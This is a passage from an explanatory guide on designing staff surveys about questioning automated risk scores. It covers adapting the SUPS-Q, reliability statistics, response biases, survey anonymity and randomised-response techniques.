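The barriers question is probably the most useful one for a manager. Among the 471 Swiss rehabilitation staff, the most common barrier was that speaking up was ineffective (38%), followed by the presence of patients (26%) and not knowing how the other person would react (25%). The Korean nurses chose fear of negative reactions most often (41%). Telling staff that they have nothing to fear would therefore address the Korean nurses' most common barrier, but not the Swiss staff's.

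The climate scales separate concepts less clearly. One of the three resignation items covers difficulty in bringing up concerns, which could reflect fear, lack of time or hierarchy as much as resignation. The other two cover the frustration of repeating oneself and the discouragement of seeing nothing change. In the rehabilitation clinics, staff gave the first item an average of 2.5 out of 7 and the others 4.2 and 3.6. Many of them apparently found speaking up easy enough but tiresome. An older questionnaire, Vanderbilt University's *Speaking Up Climate for Patient Safety (SUC-Safe) Scale* (2015), includes a direct question about whether speaking up results in meaningful change, which is a better way to measure futility.

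A vignette is a short invented case that respondents answer questions about. In the standard SUPS-Q, a senior doctor is about to examine a patient's wound without wearing gloves or disinfecting their hands. Respondents rate how realistic and how dangerous this is, how likely they would be to speak up, and how uncomfortable that would be. With a vignette, people who have had nothing to report can still answer, and everyone answers about the same event.

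Small changes to the story can alter the answers considerably. Niederhauser and Schwappach randomly gave half their respondents another version, in which the doctor shakes hands with a patient who has norovirus and goes on to the next patient without disinfecting. Their average likelihood of speaking up was 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the wound version. Staff also thought the norovirus case was more dangerous. An employer could therefore get a higher score next year just by using a more alarming story.

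Vignette answers also depend on who responds. *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital* (Schwappach, Sendlhofer and colleagues, 2019) reports an average likelihood of only 2.3 among 326 Austrian students given a version of the wound case. In the rehabilitation clinics, managers rated themselves more likely to speak up in both vignettes than other staff did, but did not report speaking up more often in the previous month. That result is a reason not to use a vignette alone, though whether vignette answers predict what people do is a question for later.

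### Adapting it to software

Replacing "colleague" with "system" throughout the SUPS-Q would not work. Four of its 11 behaviour items are about concerns in general and could be kept with light editing, but others are about colleagues who break safety rules. Anyone who knows the rule can recognise a missed hand disinfection, but staff can't tell from a risk score of 16 alone that it should have been 9. The items on noticing therefore have to cover doubt, and the employer needs to know how often people checked the score against anything else.

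The SUPS-Q also has no item on overriding an automated output, which a worker may be able to do without telling anyone, so an adapted version has to add one.

The six barriers also need replacing. "Presence of patients" might become "there was a caller on the line". The list also needs reasons that rarely arise between colleagues, such as having no way to override the program or being unable to show where it went wrong. The second reason reflects the unspoken rule about solid data.

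The vignette is the hardest part to adapt. In the hospital version, respondents read that the doctor didn't disinfect, so their answers don't show whether they would have noticed. A vignette stating that "the score is wrong" would likewise measure the courage to speak up but not the ability to spot the error. It is better to describe what the worker can see, such as a high score, a trivial complaint and an old conviction, and leave the respondent to judge whether the score is wrong.

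The Swiss researchers changed the vignette even when they were only moving from one kind of hospital to another. A working group of nine psychiatric professionals decided that hand hygiene was not a typical reason for speaking up on their wards and wrote a case about a missed suicide risk assessment instead. At the rehabilitation clinics, a group of 14 could not agree on which case was realistic, so the study tested two.

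### Trying the questions out

In a cognitive interview, a researcher gives someone the draft survey and asks them to explain each answer as they go. The researcher might ask what they took "the score" to mean, whom they were thinking of when they answered, and whether they wanted an answer that wasn't listed. In such an interview, Colin would soon have mentioned his missing override button.

Ahn and Kim interviewed seven nurses in this way for the Korean SUPS-Q and made small changes to the wording. A panel of experts had already suggested larger ones. The researchers added examples of "speaking up" because Korean nurses might not know the idea, and defined "error" as a near miss because Korean hospitals use the word for several kinds of incident. They also added "charge nurse/head nurse" where "shift supervisor" would have sounded odd. In their published table, however, the answers on discomfort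 run from "not at all uncomfortable" to "very comfortable", so both ends mean the same thing. This may only be a misprint, but an interview would catch this kind of mistake.

Any employer can run five or six interviews, and they are a better use of time than the statistics described below, which matter mainly when several answers will be combined into one score.

#### Cronbach's alpha

Adding up answers makes sense only if the questions measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to a set of questions move together. For k questions, it is

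α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions / variance of the total score)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the separate variances, and Cronbach's alpha is zero. If people who score high on one question also score high on the others, the total varies more and alpha rises towards 1. Researchers commonly accept anything above 0.7.

In the rehabilitation clinics, alpha was 0.83 for concerns, 0.82 for withheld voice and 0.90 for speaking up. For the climate scales, it was 0.80 for psychological safety and 0.74 for resignation, but only 0.65 for encouragement.

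That last figure looks worse than it is, because alpha rises with the number of questions. Take three questions that each have a variance of 1 and correlate with each other at 0.4. The total has a variance of 5.4, and alpha is 0.67. With six such questions, alpha is 0.80, even though the questions are no better. Working backwards from alpha in the same way gives an average correlation of about 0.38 for the three encouragement items and about 0.44 for the five psychological safety items, so the two scales' alphas differ mainly because of their length.

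Alpha also assumes that every question reflects the underlying attitude equally well, which is rarely true. Omega, a related measure, does not make this assumption. For the resignation scale in Korea, Ahn and Kim found an alpha of 0.67, which is below the usual threshold, but an omega of 0.77, which is above it.

A more serious problem is that a high alpha can come from badly designed questions. People who agree with everything will agree with ten favourable statements about speaking up, so their answers will be closely correlated. An employer could also get a high alpha by asking the same question ten times in slightly different words. Neither result would show whether the questions measure what they are supposed to.

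#### Factor analysis

Alpha also can't show whether the questions measure one thing or two. Factor analysis can help by finding groups of questions whose answers correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to the rest. Exploratory factor analysis derives the groups from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the groups in advance and checks how well they reproduce the pattern of answers.

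Niederhauser and Schwappach tested the three climate scales in this way, and two of three common measures showed a good fit. The comparative fit index, which compares the model with one in which no questions are related, was 0.95, and the average gap between the predicted and actual correlations was 0.048. The third measure, the RMSEA, which measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, was 0.079, above the usual limit of 0.06. In the psychiatric hospitals it was 0.096. For the rehabilitation version, the researchers advised looking at single questions or the total climate score rather than the three subscales until further studies settle the matter.

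Scales about software have had similar trouble. The most popular measure of trust in automation has 12 items, and its developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people rate videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that worked well or badly. A single factor fitted the answers poorly, and separate factors for trust and distrust fitted them better. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors, although Cronbach's alpha for all 12 items was 0.94.

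The split may partly reflect the wording, since all the trust items are favourable and all the distrust items unfavourable. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* found that a different scale with reversed items measured a single thing once the analysis allowed for acquiescence. An employer who mixes favourable and unfavourable statements could therefore find two factors where there is only one attitude.

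The trust scale also shows the risk of choosing a questionnaire because it is widely used. Its developers tested single words but published full statements, and the experts who reviewed it for HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements during development. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the scale skews answers towards the positive and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. Scharowski and colleagues argue that researchers should retest a scale after any change, even replacing "system" with "AI". By that standard, a SUPS-Q adapted for software would have to be tested as a new questionnaire.

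Most employers have too few staff to run that test. Ahn and Kim followed common advice to have five to 20 respondents per question and at least 200 in all, five times the staff of a 40-person hotline.

### A worked questionnaire

The 12 questions below are examples for a hotline like Allegheny County's, not a validated scale. The survey's introduction would name the tool and define "doubting" a score as thinking it might be wrong, even briefly and even if you did nothing about it. All questions about past events cover the last three months.

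| | Question and answers | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About how many calls with a risk score did you handle? (None; 1–50; 51–200; more than 200) | Shows how many chances the person had to doubt a score |
| 2 | On how many of those calls did you compare the score with the family's file? (None; a few; about half; most; all) | Separates people who found nothing wrong from people who did not look |
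| 3 | How many times did you doubt a score? (Never; 1–2; 3–5; 6–10; more than 10) | Filter: anyone who answers "never" goes to question 9 |
| 4 | How many of those doubts did you keep to yourself? (None; some; about half; most; all) | Measures silence as a share of doubts |
| 5 | Think of the most recent doubt. What did you do? (Followed the score; asked a colleague; asked a supervisor; went against the score; reported a fault; something else. Tick all that apply) | Keeps the different acts apart |
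| 6 | What, if anything, stopped you from doing more? (Nothing; no time; not sure enough; couldn't prove it; no way to do it; nobody would act on it; worried about someone's reaction; worried about blame; something else. Tick all that apply) | Points to a remedy |
| 7 | What happened afterwards? (The decision changed; someone explained the score; someone promised to look into it; no response; someone criticised me; I told nobody; something else. Tick all that apply) | Shows what staff learn from speaking up |
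| 8 | Did you later find out whether the score was right? (It was right; it was wrong; I never found out) | Shows whether staff can learn when to doubt |
| 9 | If you think a score is wrong, can you go against it? (Yes, alone; yes, with approval; no; don't know) | Checks authority separately from comfort |
| 10 | How easy or difficult is it to tell your supervisor that a score looks wrong? (Very easy to very difficult; I have never had reason to) | Measures comfort with one act and one listener |
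| 11 | How easy or difficult is it to report a fault to the team that maintains the tool? (Same answers) | Finds faults that stop at the supervisor's desk |
| 12 | A caller reports that a child came to school without a coat. The score is 19, and the only thing in the file is a parent's ten-year-old conviction. What would you do first? (Start the investigation; read more of the file; ask a colleague; ask a supervisor to approve closing the call; something else) | Gives everyone the same case, including people who reported no doubts |

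The vignette comes last so that it doesn't suggest a particular kind of mistake before people try to recall their own experiences. The questions about ease come after those about events because someone who has just claimed to be comfortable questioning outputs may be reluctant to admit to keeping quiet.

The answers should not be combined into a single "comfort score". *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior*, a recent study that used the SUPS-Q, kept that questionnaire's three behaviour scales separate because they measure different things. The 12 questions here have less in common than those scales do, so Cronbach's alpha would be meaningless for them.

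With this questionnaire, the four workers no longer look alike. Dennis finds it very hard to tell his supervisor that a score looks wrong, but he has kept none of his doubts to himself. Ruth has no trouble telling her supervisor, but has never reported a fault. Colin answers "no" to question 9, and his manager learns about the button. Joan has handled more than 200 calls, compared a few of the scores with the files and doubted none. Her manager still can't tell whether those scores were right, but now knows that she hardly ever checked.

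## Social desirability and fear: how answers get bent

So far, the four hotline workers have answered every question honestly, but real employees sometimes don't. Social desirability bias is the shift in answers that occurs when people report what looks good rather than what is true. For example, Joan might be embarrassed to say that she compares only "a few" scores with the family's file, and tick "about half" instead. Her manager would then think she had checked many scores and found nothing wrong.

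### Impressing others and flattering oneself

Joan might exaggerate knowingly, or she might sincerely remember herself as more careful than she is. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus separated these two cases in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984). The first is impression management, a deliberate attempt to look good to others, and the second is self-deception, a flattering view of oneself, honestly held.

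Paulhus compared people's scores on several measures of desirable responding under anonymous and public conditions. Scores on the measures most closely tied to impression management rose the most in public. People have little reason to exaggerate for an audience that can't identify them. But someone who sincerely agrees that "I am a completely rational person", a sample statement from UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)*, will agree just as readily in private. Anonymity may therefore make staff more candid if they are trying to impress their manager, but it can't change what they believe about themselves.

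*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) points out that even respondents who are certain of their anonymity may feel uncomfortable admitting something that conflicts with how they prefer to see themselves.

People also differ in what they think looks good. Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* describes a later version of the theory that distinguishes "agentic" from "communal" content. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) explains that deliberate agentic responding promotes one's competence and fearlessness, while the communal kind plays down one's faults. A worker who wants to look fearless might overstate how often they challenge scores, and one who wants to look easy to work with might leave out arguments they had over them.

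### Fear

A frightened person may also give a false answer, but mainly to stay out of trouble. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, use the broader term "sensitivity bias" partly for this reason. They count employers among the authorities whose reaction people may fear, along with governments and armed groups. In their theory, bias occurs only when four things are true:

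- The respondent has an audience in mind, such as a supervisor.
- The respondent thinks the audience could work out their answer, at least roughly.
- The respondent thinks the audience prefers a particular answer.
- The respondent expects a different answer to have a cost, such as embarrassment or lost pay.

The audience can be the respondent. People always know their own answers, which is why a promise of anonymity does so little about self-flattery.

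In a survey about speaking up, the fear being measured also distorts the answers. A worker who expects punishment for challenging a score may also expect punishment for telling the employer that doing so feels unsafe.

Blair and colleagues define the bias as the share of people who report something minus the share for whom it is true. If some uncomfortable people claim to be comfortable, and nobody does the reverse, then

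bias = share who are uncomfortable × share of those people who claim to be comfortable

Suppose eight of the 40 workers at one hotline are uncomfortable questioning scores, and one of the eight hides it. This bias raises reported comfort by 2.5 percentage points (20% × 12.5%), from 80% to 82.5%. At a harsher hotline, 20 of the 40 workers are uncomfortable and 12 of them hide it. There the bias raises reported comfort by 30 points (50% × 60%), from 50% to 80%. The two hotlines report nearly the same comfort, although the second has two and a half times as many uncomfortable workers.

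### Which way the answers bend

Staff may feel several pressures at once. The directions in this table are reasoned guesses.

| What the worker thinks | Reported comfort | Reported challenges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A good professional thinks for themselves | Up | Up |
| Everyone here is supposed to be enthusiastic about AI | Up | Down |
| Management punishes critics | Up | Down |
| This software will cost me my job | Down | Up |

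A manager who has championed an AI tool would like to hear that staff feel free to question it and that they rarely need to, so enthusiasm for AI leads staff to report more comfort with questioning and less actual questioning. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas expects people to overstate their use of AI where their employer encourages it, whereas students, who often feel they shouldn't be using it, understate theirs. A worker who overstates how much they rely on a tool may well understate how often they questioned it.

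The last row is the least certain. A worker who expects the software to replace them has a reason to make it look unreliable, and one with a grievance may use the survey to say that nobody listens. But a worker who is worried about being laid off next may want to seem cooperative and so give more favorable answers.

Professional pride, enthusiasm and fear probably make reported comfort too high in most workplaces. This is only a presumption, because one strong grievance could outweigh all three, and researchers do not seem to have measured the net bias for this question. Staff probably also underreport staying silent, since few people like to admit that they doubted a child's risk score and did nothing. It is unclear whether the reported number of challenges is too high or too low.

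Opposite biases can also cancel out. Suppose a hotline has 20 veterans and 20 temporary workers, and 14 in each group are truly comfortable questioning the software. Seventeen veterans say they are, some of them out of pride. Only 11 temporary workers say so, because they expect the software to replace them. The overall figure of 70% is correct, but the manager sees a false gap of 30 points between the groups. If both groups had exaggerated by the same amount, the comparison between them would have been accurate, but the overall figure would have been too high.

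Some staff may have no definite attitude for a survey answer to match or distort, although Blair and colleagues assume that everyone has one. Someone who has never doubted an automated score, for example, may have no settled feeling about challenging one.

A manager can't correct for these biases just by being suspicious of good results. In an experiment in *Inference from Biased Polls*, people used poll answers to guess how others had behaved in eight situations. They were reasonably sceptical of the answers, but their scepticism was poorly matched to the actual bias.

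### How large the bias is

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017 and found 487. In a list experiment, people say only how many items on a list apply to them, so nobody learns whether the sensitive one does. They analysed 264 of the experiments, from 92 papers, in which researchers had expected a bias and had also asked the question directly. They estimated the bias by subtracting the list result from the direct one, so a positive number means that more people claimed the sensitive item when asked directly.

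| Topic | Expected bias | Studies | Average bias, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling one's vote | Underreporting | 19 | −8 (−13 to −4) |
| Voting | Overreporting | 10 | +7 (−1 to +14) |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | 9 | +4 (−2 to +9) |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | 12 | −1 (−7 to +4) |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Underreporting | 16 | −1 (−8 to +6) |
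| Tolerance about sexual orientation | Overreporting | 5 | −2 (−19 to +14) |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | 13 | −8 (−16 to 0) |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | 21 | +14 (+7 to +21) |

A later note, *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, corrects several numbers in the text of the article, but these averages stand.

Most of the average biases are below ten points, and those for prejudice are close to zero, which surprised Blair and colleagues. The bias is much larger for support of authoritarian regimes, where people have a powerful audience to fear. Individual biases also vary widely around these averages. For support of such regimes, Blair and colleagues estimate that half of the true biases lie between 5 and 24 points.

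The results for voting and prejudice carry over only partly to a staff survey. Respondents in those studies were mostly answering a stranger who had no power over them. Employees are answering their employer's questions about itself, and the employer probably prefers certain answers and decides who gets promoted. A workplace where staff are afraid is therefore closer to the authoritarian cases, though losing a job is a much smaller threat than prison. Blair and colleagues also cite research on Russian voters who may have had their employer in mind when answering, because employers can retaliate in their own ways.

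List experiments give imprecise estimates even for politics, so the review can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points for most topics, but not smaller ones. They also can't detect sincere self-flattery. A professional who wrongly believes that they question everything would give the same answer whether asked directly or through a list, so the estimated bias would be zero.

Bursztyn and colleagues avoid this problem by reviewing studies that compared each person's answers with records. In five decades of Norwegian election surveys, 96% of answers about voting matched the official register. Among Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax, 85% denied it. A question about feeling comfortable is probably closer to the Norwegian question about voting, since neither a yes nor a no admits wrongdoing. A question about doubts that a worker kept quiet is more sensitive, because in child protection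 an honest answer could sound like an admission of negligence.

No record exists of how comfortable staff actually are, so an employer can't calculate the bias by checking answers against it, and has no basis for subtracting a standard ten points from the result.

### Social desirability scales

Some researchers try to measure each person's tendency to give flattering answers and then adjust the other results for it. The Marlowe-Crowne scale, from 1960, has 33 statements that people mark as true or false. The BIDR has 40, each rated on a seven-point scale. Such scales describe admirable but rare conduct, such as always obeying the law even when there is no chance of getting caught. Researchers assume that anyone who claims many of these virtues is exaggerating.

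One objection to adjusting for social desirability is that some people really are unusually virtuous. Dennis, who argues with his supervisor every time a score looks wrong, may also never gossip and always return what he borrows. If he says so on the social desirability scale, the adjustment would treat his honest answers about challenging scores as inflated.

Lanz and colleagues tested what social desirability scales measure by combining 41 samples, with a total of 8,980 people who had filled in a scale and played an economic game. In one such game, a player receives money and decides how much to give to someone else. Lanz and colleagues reasoned that high scorers should be less generous than others if they exaggerate their virtues, and more generous if they are truly virtuous. The correlation between scale scores and generosity was 0.04, which supports neither view.

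The test is not quite decisive, because a scale could measure exaggeration perfectly and still have no correlation with generosity if generous and selfish people exaggerate equally. The correlation was also slightly higher in games with imaginary money (0.07) than in games with real money (0.02), as one would expect if some high scorers are generous only when it costs them nothing. But an employer who wants to adjust individual answers needs to know which high scorers are exaggerating, and the scales can't identify them. Lanz and colleagues advise against using the scales at all.

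Other evidence also suggests that social desirability scales are not much use. Connelly and Chang (2016), in *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style in Social Desirability*, note that such scales have generally failed to make personality measures more valid. The three meta-analyses in *Social desirability in environmental psychology research* found correlations of only 0.06 to 0.11 between the scales and self-reported environmental behaviour, intentions and attitudes. These low correlations could mean that people exaggerated little in their reports, or that the scales are bad at detecting exaggeration.

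Adding the Marlowe-Crowne scale would also nearly quadruple the length of the 12-question hotline survey, and staff might reasonably wonder why their employer is asking about personal habits such as gossiping.

### Neutral and permissive wording

Neutral wording, such as "How easy or difficult is it?", has no downside. Permissive wording goes further and is meant to make the embarrassing answer easier to give. Before asking about doubts staff kept to themselves, the hotline survey could include the sentence "On busy shifts, people sometimes let a score stand even though they have doubts about it."

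Bursztyn and colleagues found mixed evidence for using forgiving wording in sensitive questions. Belli and colleagues (2006) made reports of voting modestly more accurate by offering face-saving answers. Näher and Krumpal (2012) tried forgiving wording on four sensitive topics and found no consistent difference. A forgiving preface can backfire by drawing attention to the question's sensitivity or by suggesting that the employer expects a confession. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping the preface under 25 words and avoiding moral terms such as "responsible".

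In a short staff survey, the answer options are probably enough to present silence as ordinary. For example, the question "How many of those doubts did you keep to yourself?" offers "some", "about half" and "most" alongside "none". A large employer could test a preface with the same purpose by showing it to a random half of staff. If that half admitted to more silence, it would not prove that their answers were more accurate, because some people might just be agreeing with the preface.

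### Asking about colleagues

Another way around embarrassment is to ask people what their colleagues do. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tried this with 338 university students in *Underreporting of AI use* (2026). About 60% said they used AI, but almost 90% said their peers did. When the researchers showed these figures to another group and asked what explained the gap, the main answer was reluctance to admit to using AI. Imas therefore thinks the true figure is closer to 90%, but acknowledges that the study had no record of actual use.

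The public broadcaster KQED notes that the students may instead have overestimated their peers' use, or that both may have happened. The second group's explanation doesn't settle this, because its members couldn't see what the students did either. The two questions also measure different things. If 60 of 100 students use AI and everyone knows at least one of them, all 100 could truthfully say their peers use it.

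Suppose one worker at a hotline got into trouble for challenging a score and has kept quiet ever since. If the survey asks, "Do you know of colleagues who keep doubts to themselves?", all the others might say yes and be thinking of the same person.

Silence is also much harder to see than AI use. A worker may overhear a colleague arguing with a supervisor, but won't notice one who doubts a score and says nothing. Questions about colleagues would therefore tend to pick up arguments and miss silence. Bursztyn and colleagues warn about pluralistic ignorance, in which people systematically misjudge what their peers do or think. If everyone at the hotline privately distrusts the score but assumes the others trust it, their answers about colleagues would repeat that mistake.

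The answers can still describe the team's reputation for openness. An employer can ask both "How easy is it for you to tell your supervisor that a score looks wrong?" and "How easy is it for people on your shift?" If the second answer is much less favourable, some staff may be hiding their own discomfort. They may also be right that their colleagues find it harder.

### Finding out what people are protecting

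Fear, the wish to impress others and self-flattery can all lead workers to say that questioning an automated output is "very easy", but each needs a different remedy. Frightened staff need protection they trust and managers who stop punishing critics. Softer wording does not help someone who thinks the supervisor will read the form.

Privacy while answering may be enough to get honest answers from staff who want to impress. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment that randomly assigned people to a telephone or web survey about a local election. On the telephone, 4.2% wrongly claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web. A hotline manager should therefore not collect answers in person or go through the survey aloud in a team meeting.

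Privacy doesn't reduce self-flattery. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest forgiving wording or questions about other people, with the drawbacks already described. They also suggest paying people for accurate answers, but there is no correct answer against which to check a reported feeling of comfort. It is more practical to ask workers about the last time they doubted an output, which leaves less room for a flattering generalisation, and to compare the team's answers with its override records.

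To find out which motive is affecting answers, an employer can ask staff about the survey itself. Two questions at the end would provide most of the information needed: "Who do you think could find out how you answered?" and "Which answers do you think management would like to see?" Blair and colleagues recommend collecting beliefs like these through surveys or focus groups. People can be quite mistaken about who is behind a survey. Respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of public opinion surveys in Africa, disagreed widely about who had sponsored it.

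Frightened staff may answer these questions less than candidly too, so an outsider might learn more by asking a few people the same questions in conversation. If several of them say their supervisor will recognise their answers, the employer should deal with that before changing the wording.

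## Anonymity, confidentiality and deniability

Staff who suspect that their supervisor will recognise their answers are sometimes right, because employers often promise "anonymity" for surveys that offer something weaker.

A survey is anonymous if nobody can link an answer to a person, and confidential if somebody can but promises not to reveal the link. If a research firm emails each of a hotline's 40 workers a personal link and reports only totals to the manager, the survey is confidential, even if the invitation calls it anonymous. A survey offers plausible deniability if even an identified answer could have an innocent explanation. If the firm's files leak, a supervisor may read that a certain worker answered "yes" to a question about keeping quiet out of fear. The promise of confidentiality no longer protects the worker, but if everyone knows that the software records some "yes" answers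 at random, the worker can say that this was one of them.

Information can also leak without anyone stealing files. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023), a study of surveys in garment factories, points out that an employer reveals something whenever it acts on a report. If a hotline manager sends one supervisor on a course about listening to staff, that supervisor will wonder who complained, and on a small shift there may be only a few candidates.

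In a confidential survey, the employer knows who has answered, so it can send reminders only to the others, stop anyone from answering twice, and compare people's answers with their override records. An employer that needs to do these things should call the survey confidential rather than anonymous and explain who can see what.

### Ways to identify people in an "anonymous" survey

The easiest way to identify a respondent is through the login. *Vision*, a short paper by Blanchard and Gabasova that grew out of designing a private survey system for a French university, notes that organisers commonly email each person a unique code to prevent repeat answers. Staff can't tell whether anyone is using the codes to track them. Blanchard and Gabasova suggest codes made of two common words, which colleagues can swap before using them. Each code still works only once, but the organisers no longer know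 who used which.

Removing names and codes doesn't help much if the organisers keep each person's full set of answers together. In the worked questionnaire for the hotline, the questions about the number of calls, the number of doubts and the authority to override have four, five and four possible answers. Together they allow 80 combinations, twice as many as there are workers. A supervisor who knows that only one person on the team handles fewer than 50 calls a quarter could find that person's row and read their other answers.

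Blanchard and Gabasova recommend storing the answers to each question separately, in shuffled order, so that nobody can reassemble one person's responses. This also prevents the employer from comparing a person's answers to different questions. The hotline manager, for example, would want to know whether the people who doubted no scores had checked any against the family's file. To allow such comparisons, Blanchard and Gabasova propose choosing them in advance and publishing the list. The respondent's browser then sends each chosen pair of answers as an extra item, and no others.

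Free-text answers are harder to keep anonymous. If a worker writes "I was told off in March for querying the score on the twins", the supervisor will know who wrote it. Even if the mention of the twins is removed, the supervisor probably remembers telling someone off in March. A favourite phrase or a spelling mistake can identify other workers. The employer can leave out comment boxes, or have an outsider read the comments and report only the themes. If it keeps the boxes, a warning beside them not to describe particular cases is more useful than a general promise on the first page.

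Someone who can see the results while the survey is still open can often work out who gave which answer. If the total goes from six uncomfortable workers to seven just after a certain worker leaves the computer, that worker was probably the seventh. Blanchard and Gabasova would therefore release no results until the survey closes. They think the person most likely to snoop is a manager or someone in human resources with limited technical skill, so they also recommend a server run by someone with no links to the staff.

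### Nine out of twelve

Tables of results can reveal an individual answer even when every number in them is a total. Suppose 12 people on one shift answer the survey, and the report contains these two lines:

| Group | Respondents | Comfortable questioning the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole shift | 12 | 9 |
| More than a year's service | 11 | 9 |

The second line leaves out only the newcomer and includes all nine comfortable workers. The newcomer is therefore not comfortable, and everybody on the shift knows who that is.

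Publishing percentages wouldn't have helped, because the report would have shown 75% of 12 and 82% of 11, and each can only mean nine people.

Employers usually try to prevent this by setting a minimum group size, often five or ten, below which they publish no results. Both groups here are well above the minimum. The rule would have hidden a line for "less than a year's service", which covers one person, but readers can work out that line by subtracting one group's results from the other's. To be safe, the employer has to apply the minimum to the difference between any two published groups as well as to the groups themselves. With a minimum of five, it could publish the second line only if at least five people on the shift had served for less than a year.

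The same subtraction works across reports. If the shift's results covered 11 people last month and the same 11 plus a new colleague this month, anyone who assumes the 11 haven't changed their answers can work out the newcomer's. It also works between departments. If only one other small team took part, a manager who receives results for their own department and the whole organisation can work out that team's results.

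A minimum group size also fails to hide individual answers when everyone in the group answers the same way. If none of the ten people on the night shift reports feeling comfortable questioning automated outputs, the group is large enough to publish, and the supervisor learns how all ten answered.

Hiding a result can also reveal it. Blanchard and Gabasova imagine a company with three 60-year-old men and no women of that age. If all three men report something sensitive, a table by age identifies them, but it might not if one of them had answered differently. If the system hides the table only when it would identify someone, an alert reader can infer what was in it. Blanchard and Gabasova propose pairing such a question with another one in advance and hiding both results whenever either needs to be hidden, so that readers can't tell which one it was. This loses more data, and they left the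 idea out of their own system because it seemed too complex for that system's purpose.

For a hotline with 40 workers, the simplest way to protect respondents is to publish very few breakdowns. If the manager mainly wants to know which shifts have a problem, the report can give results by shift and leave out length of service, age and contract type. The breakdowns have to be chosen before anyone sees the answers, because the one that looks most interesting afterwards is often the one that identifies somebody.

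### Whether anonymity changes the answers

People admit to more when they are anonymous, and in the experiments by Paulhus described earlier, they also claimed fewer virtues. Researchers have often taken such results as proof that anonymous answers are more honest. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) dispute this in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*. Someone who can't be held accountable for an answer has less reason to lie, but also less reason to think carefully.

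Lelkes and colleagues ran three studies with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led the students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. It also led to more "satisficing", which means giving an acceptable answer without making the effort to find the right one.

Careless answers can be mistaken for candour. Suppose 15% of 400 employees have kept quiet about a doubtful output because they were afraid, and all of them would admit it even in a named survey. If anonymity leads 40 of the 400 to tick "yes" or "no" at random, about 20 of those 40 will tick "yes", along with 54 of the other 360, for a total of 74, or 18.5%. An employer that compared this with the 15% from an earlier, named survey would conclude that anonymity had made people more open, when the random answers caused the whole increase.

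Students filling in a researcher's questionnaire have less at stake than employees who want their workplace to improve, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller in a staff survey. The loss probably also depends on the question. Someone who isn't concentrating can still say whether their supervisor is easy to talk to, but counting the scores they doubted in the last three months takes some effort. Keeping the questionnaire short would reduce the problem, as would telling staff what the employer changed after the last survey.

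Frightened people should still be able to answer anonymously. But because of these problems, an increase in admissions alone can't show that a new survey method is better, and the same objection applies to the more sophisticated methods below.

### Dice and lists

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way for people to answer a sensitive question without revealing anything definite about themselves. In one common version, each respondent secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a 1 or a 2 must say "yes" whatever the truth is, and everyone else answers honestly. The researcher never sees the die, so they can't tell whether a particular "yes" was an honest answer or was required by the roll.

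The researcher can still estimate the total. If p is the true share of people who would answer "yes", the share who say it should be

1/3 + 2/3 × p

Suppose 43.3% of staff say "yes". A third of all staff had to say "yes" whatever the truth, which leaves ten percentage points. Those ten points come from the two-thirds who answered honestly, so the true share is 10 ÷ (2/3), or 15%.

The list experiments mentioned earlier don't need a die. The researcher randomly divides the staff into two halves and shows the first half four harmless statements, such as "I worked a night shift last month" and "I ate lunch at my desk yesterday". The second half sees the same four statements plus a fifth, "I let a score stand that I thought was wrong because I feared the consequences". People report only how many statements are true of them. If the average is 1.90 in the first half and 2.05 in the second, the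 difference of 0.15 means the fifth statement is true of about 15% of staff.

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, describes both techniques as ways to study how common sensitive attitudes and behaviours are. By design, neither can show what any individual thinks, but both need a lot of people. If each half of the list experiment has 200 people and their counts have a standard deviation of 1, the 15% estimate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The list also doesn't protect anyone who answers "five", because they have admitted to the sensitive statement.

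These methods have had mixed results with the public. Holbrook and Krosnick, in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, found that a list experiment significantly reduced the share of Americans who claimed to have voted in a national telephone survey, which suggests that some people had been lying when asked directly. But when Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tried randomised response in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys, people were either unable or unwilling to follow the procedure properly. However, Boudreau and colleagues cite a 2016 validation study by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro as evidence that randomised response does better than direct questions, at least in large one-off surveys.

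### How the protection unravels

Someone might understandably ignore the die. If a hotline worker who has never kept quiet about a score rolls a 2, the worker has to tell the employer "yes, I let a score stand because I was afraid". That answer is false and embarrassing, the worker gives it for the benefit of colleagues, and nobody will know if the worker says "no" instead.

Each person who does this makes a "yes" riskier for everyone else. Suppose 60 of 400 employees really have kept quiet out of fear, and all 60 say "yes".

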